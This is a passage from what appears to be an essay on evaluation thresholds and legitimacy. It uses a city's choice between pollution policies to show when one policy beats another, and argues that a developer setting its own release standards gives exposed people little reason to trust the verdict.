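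The city's third option is to state when each policy is better. The first policy is better only if lowering ozone from 8 to 7 matters more than lowering the other three pollutants from 7 to 1, 2 and 1. Recoding the scores doesn't change this condition, and most people could judge whether it holds. The limit of 0.23 for X and Y has the same form, although it also depends on the panel's values.

Legitimacy depends on who makes the judgement and how. Roberts and colleagues define it as meeting cultural, historical, organisational and legal constraints on how information is collected and used. A school can legitimately set minimum standards for its own purchases. If a developer sets the standards for its own release and can revise them after testing, its verdict may be meaningful and useful, but the people exposed to the system have little reason to accept it.
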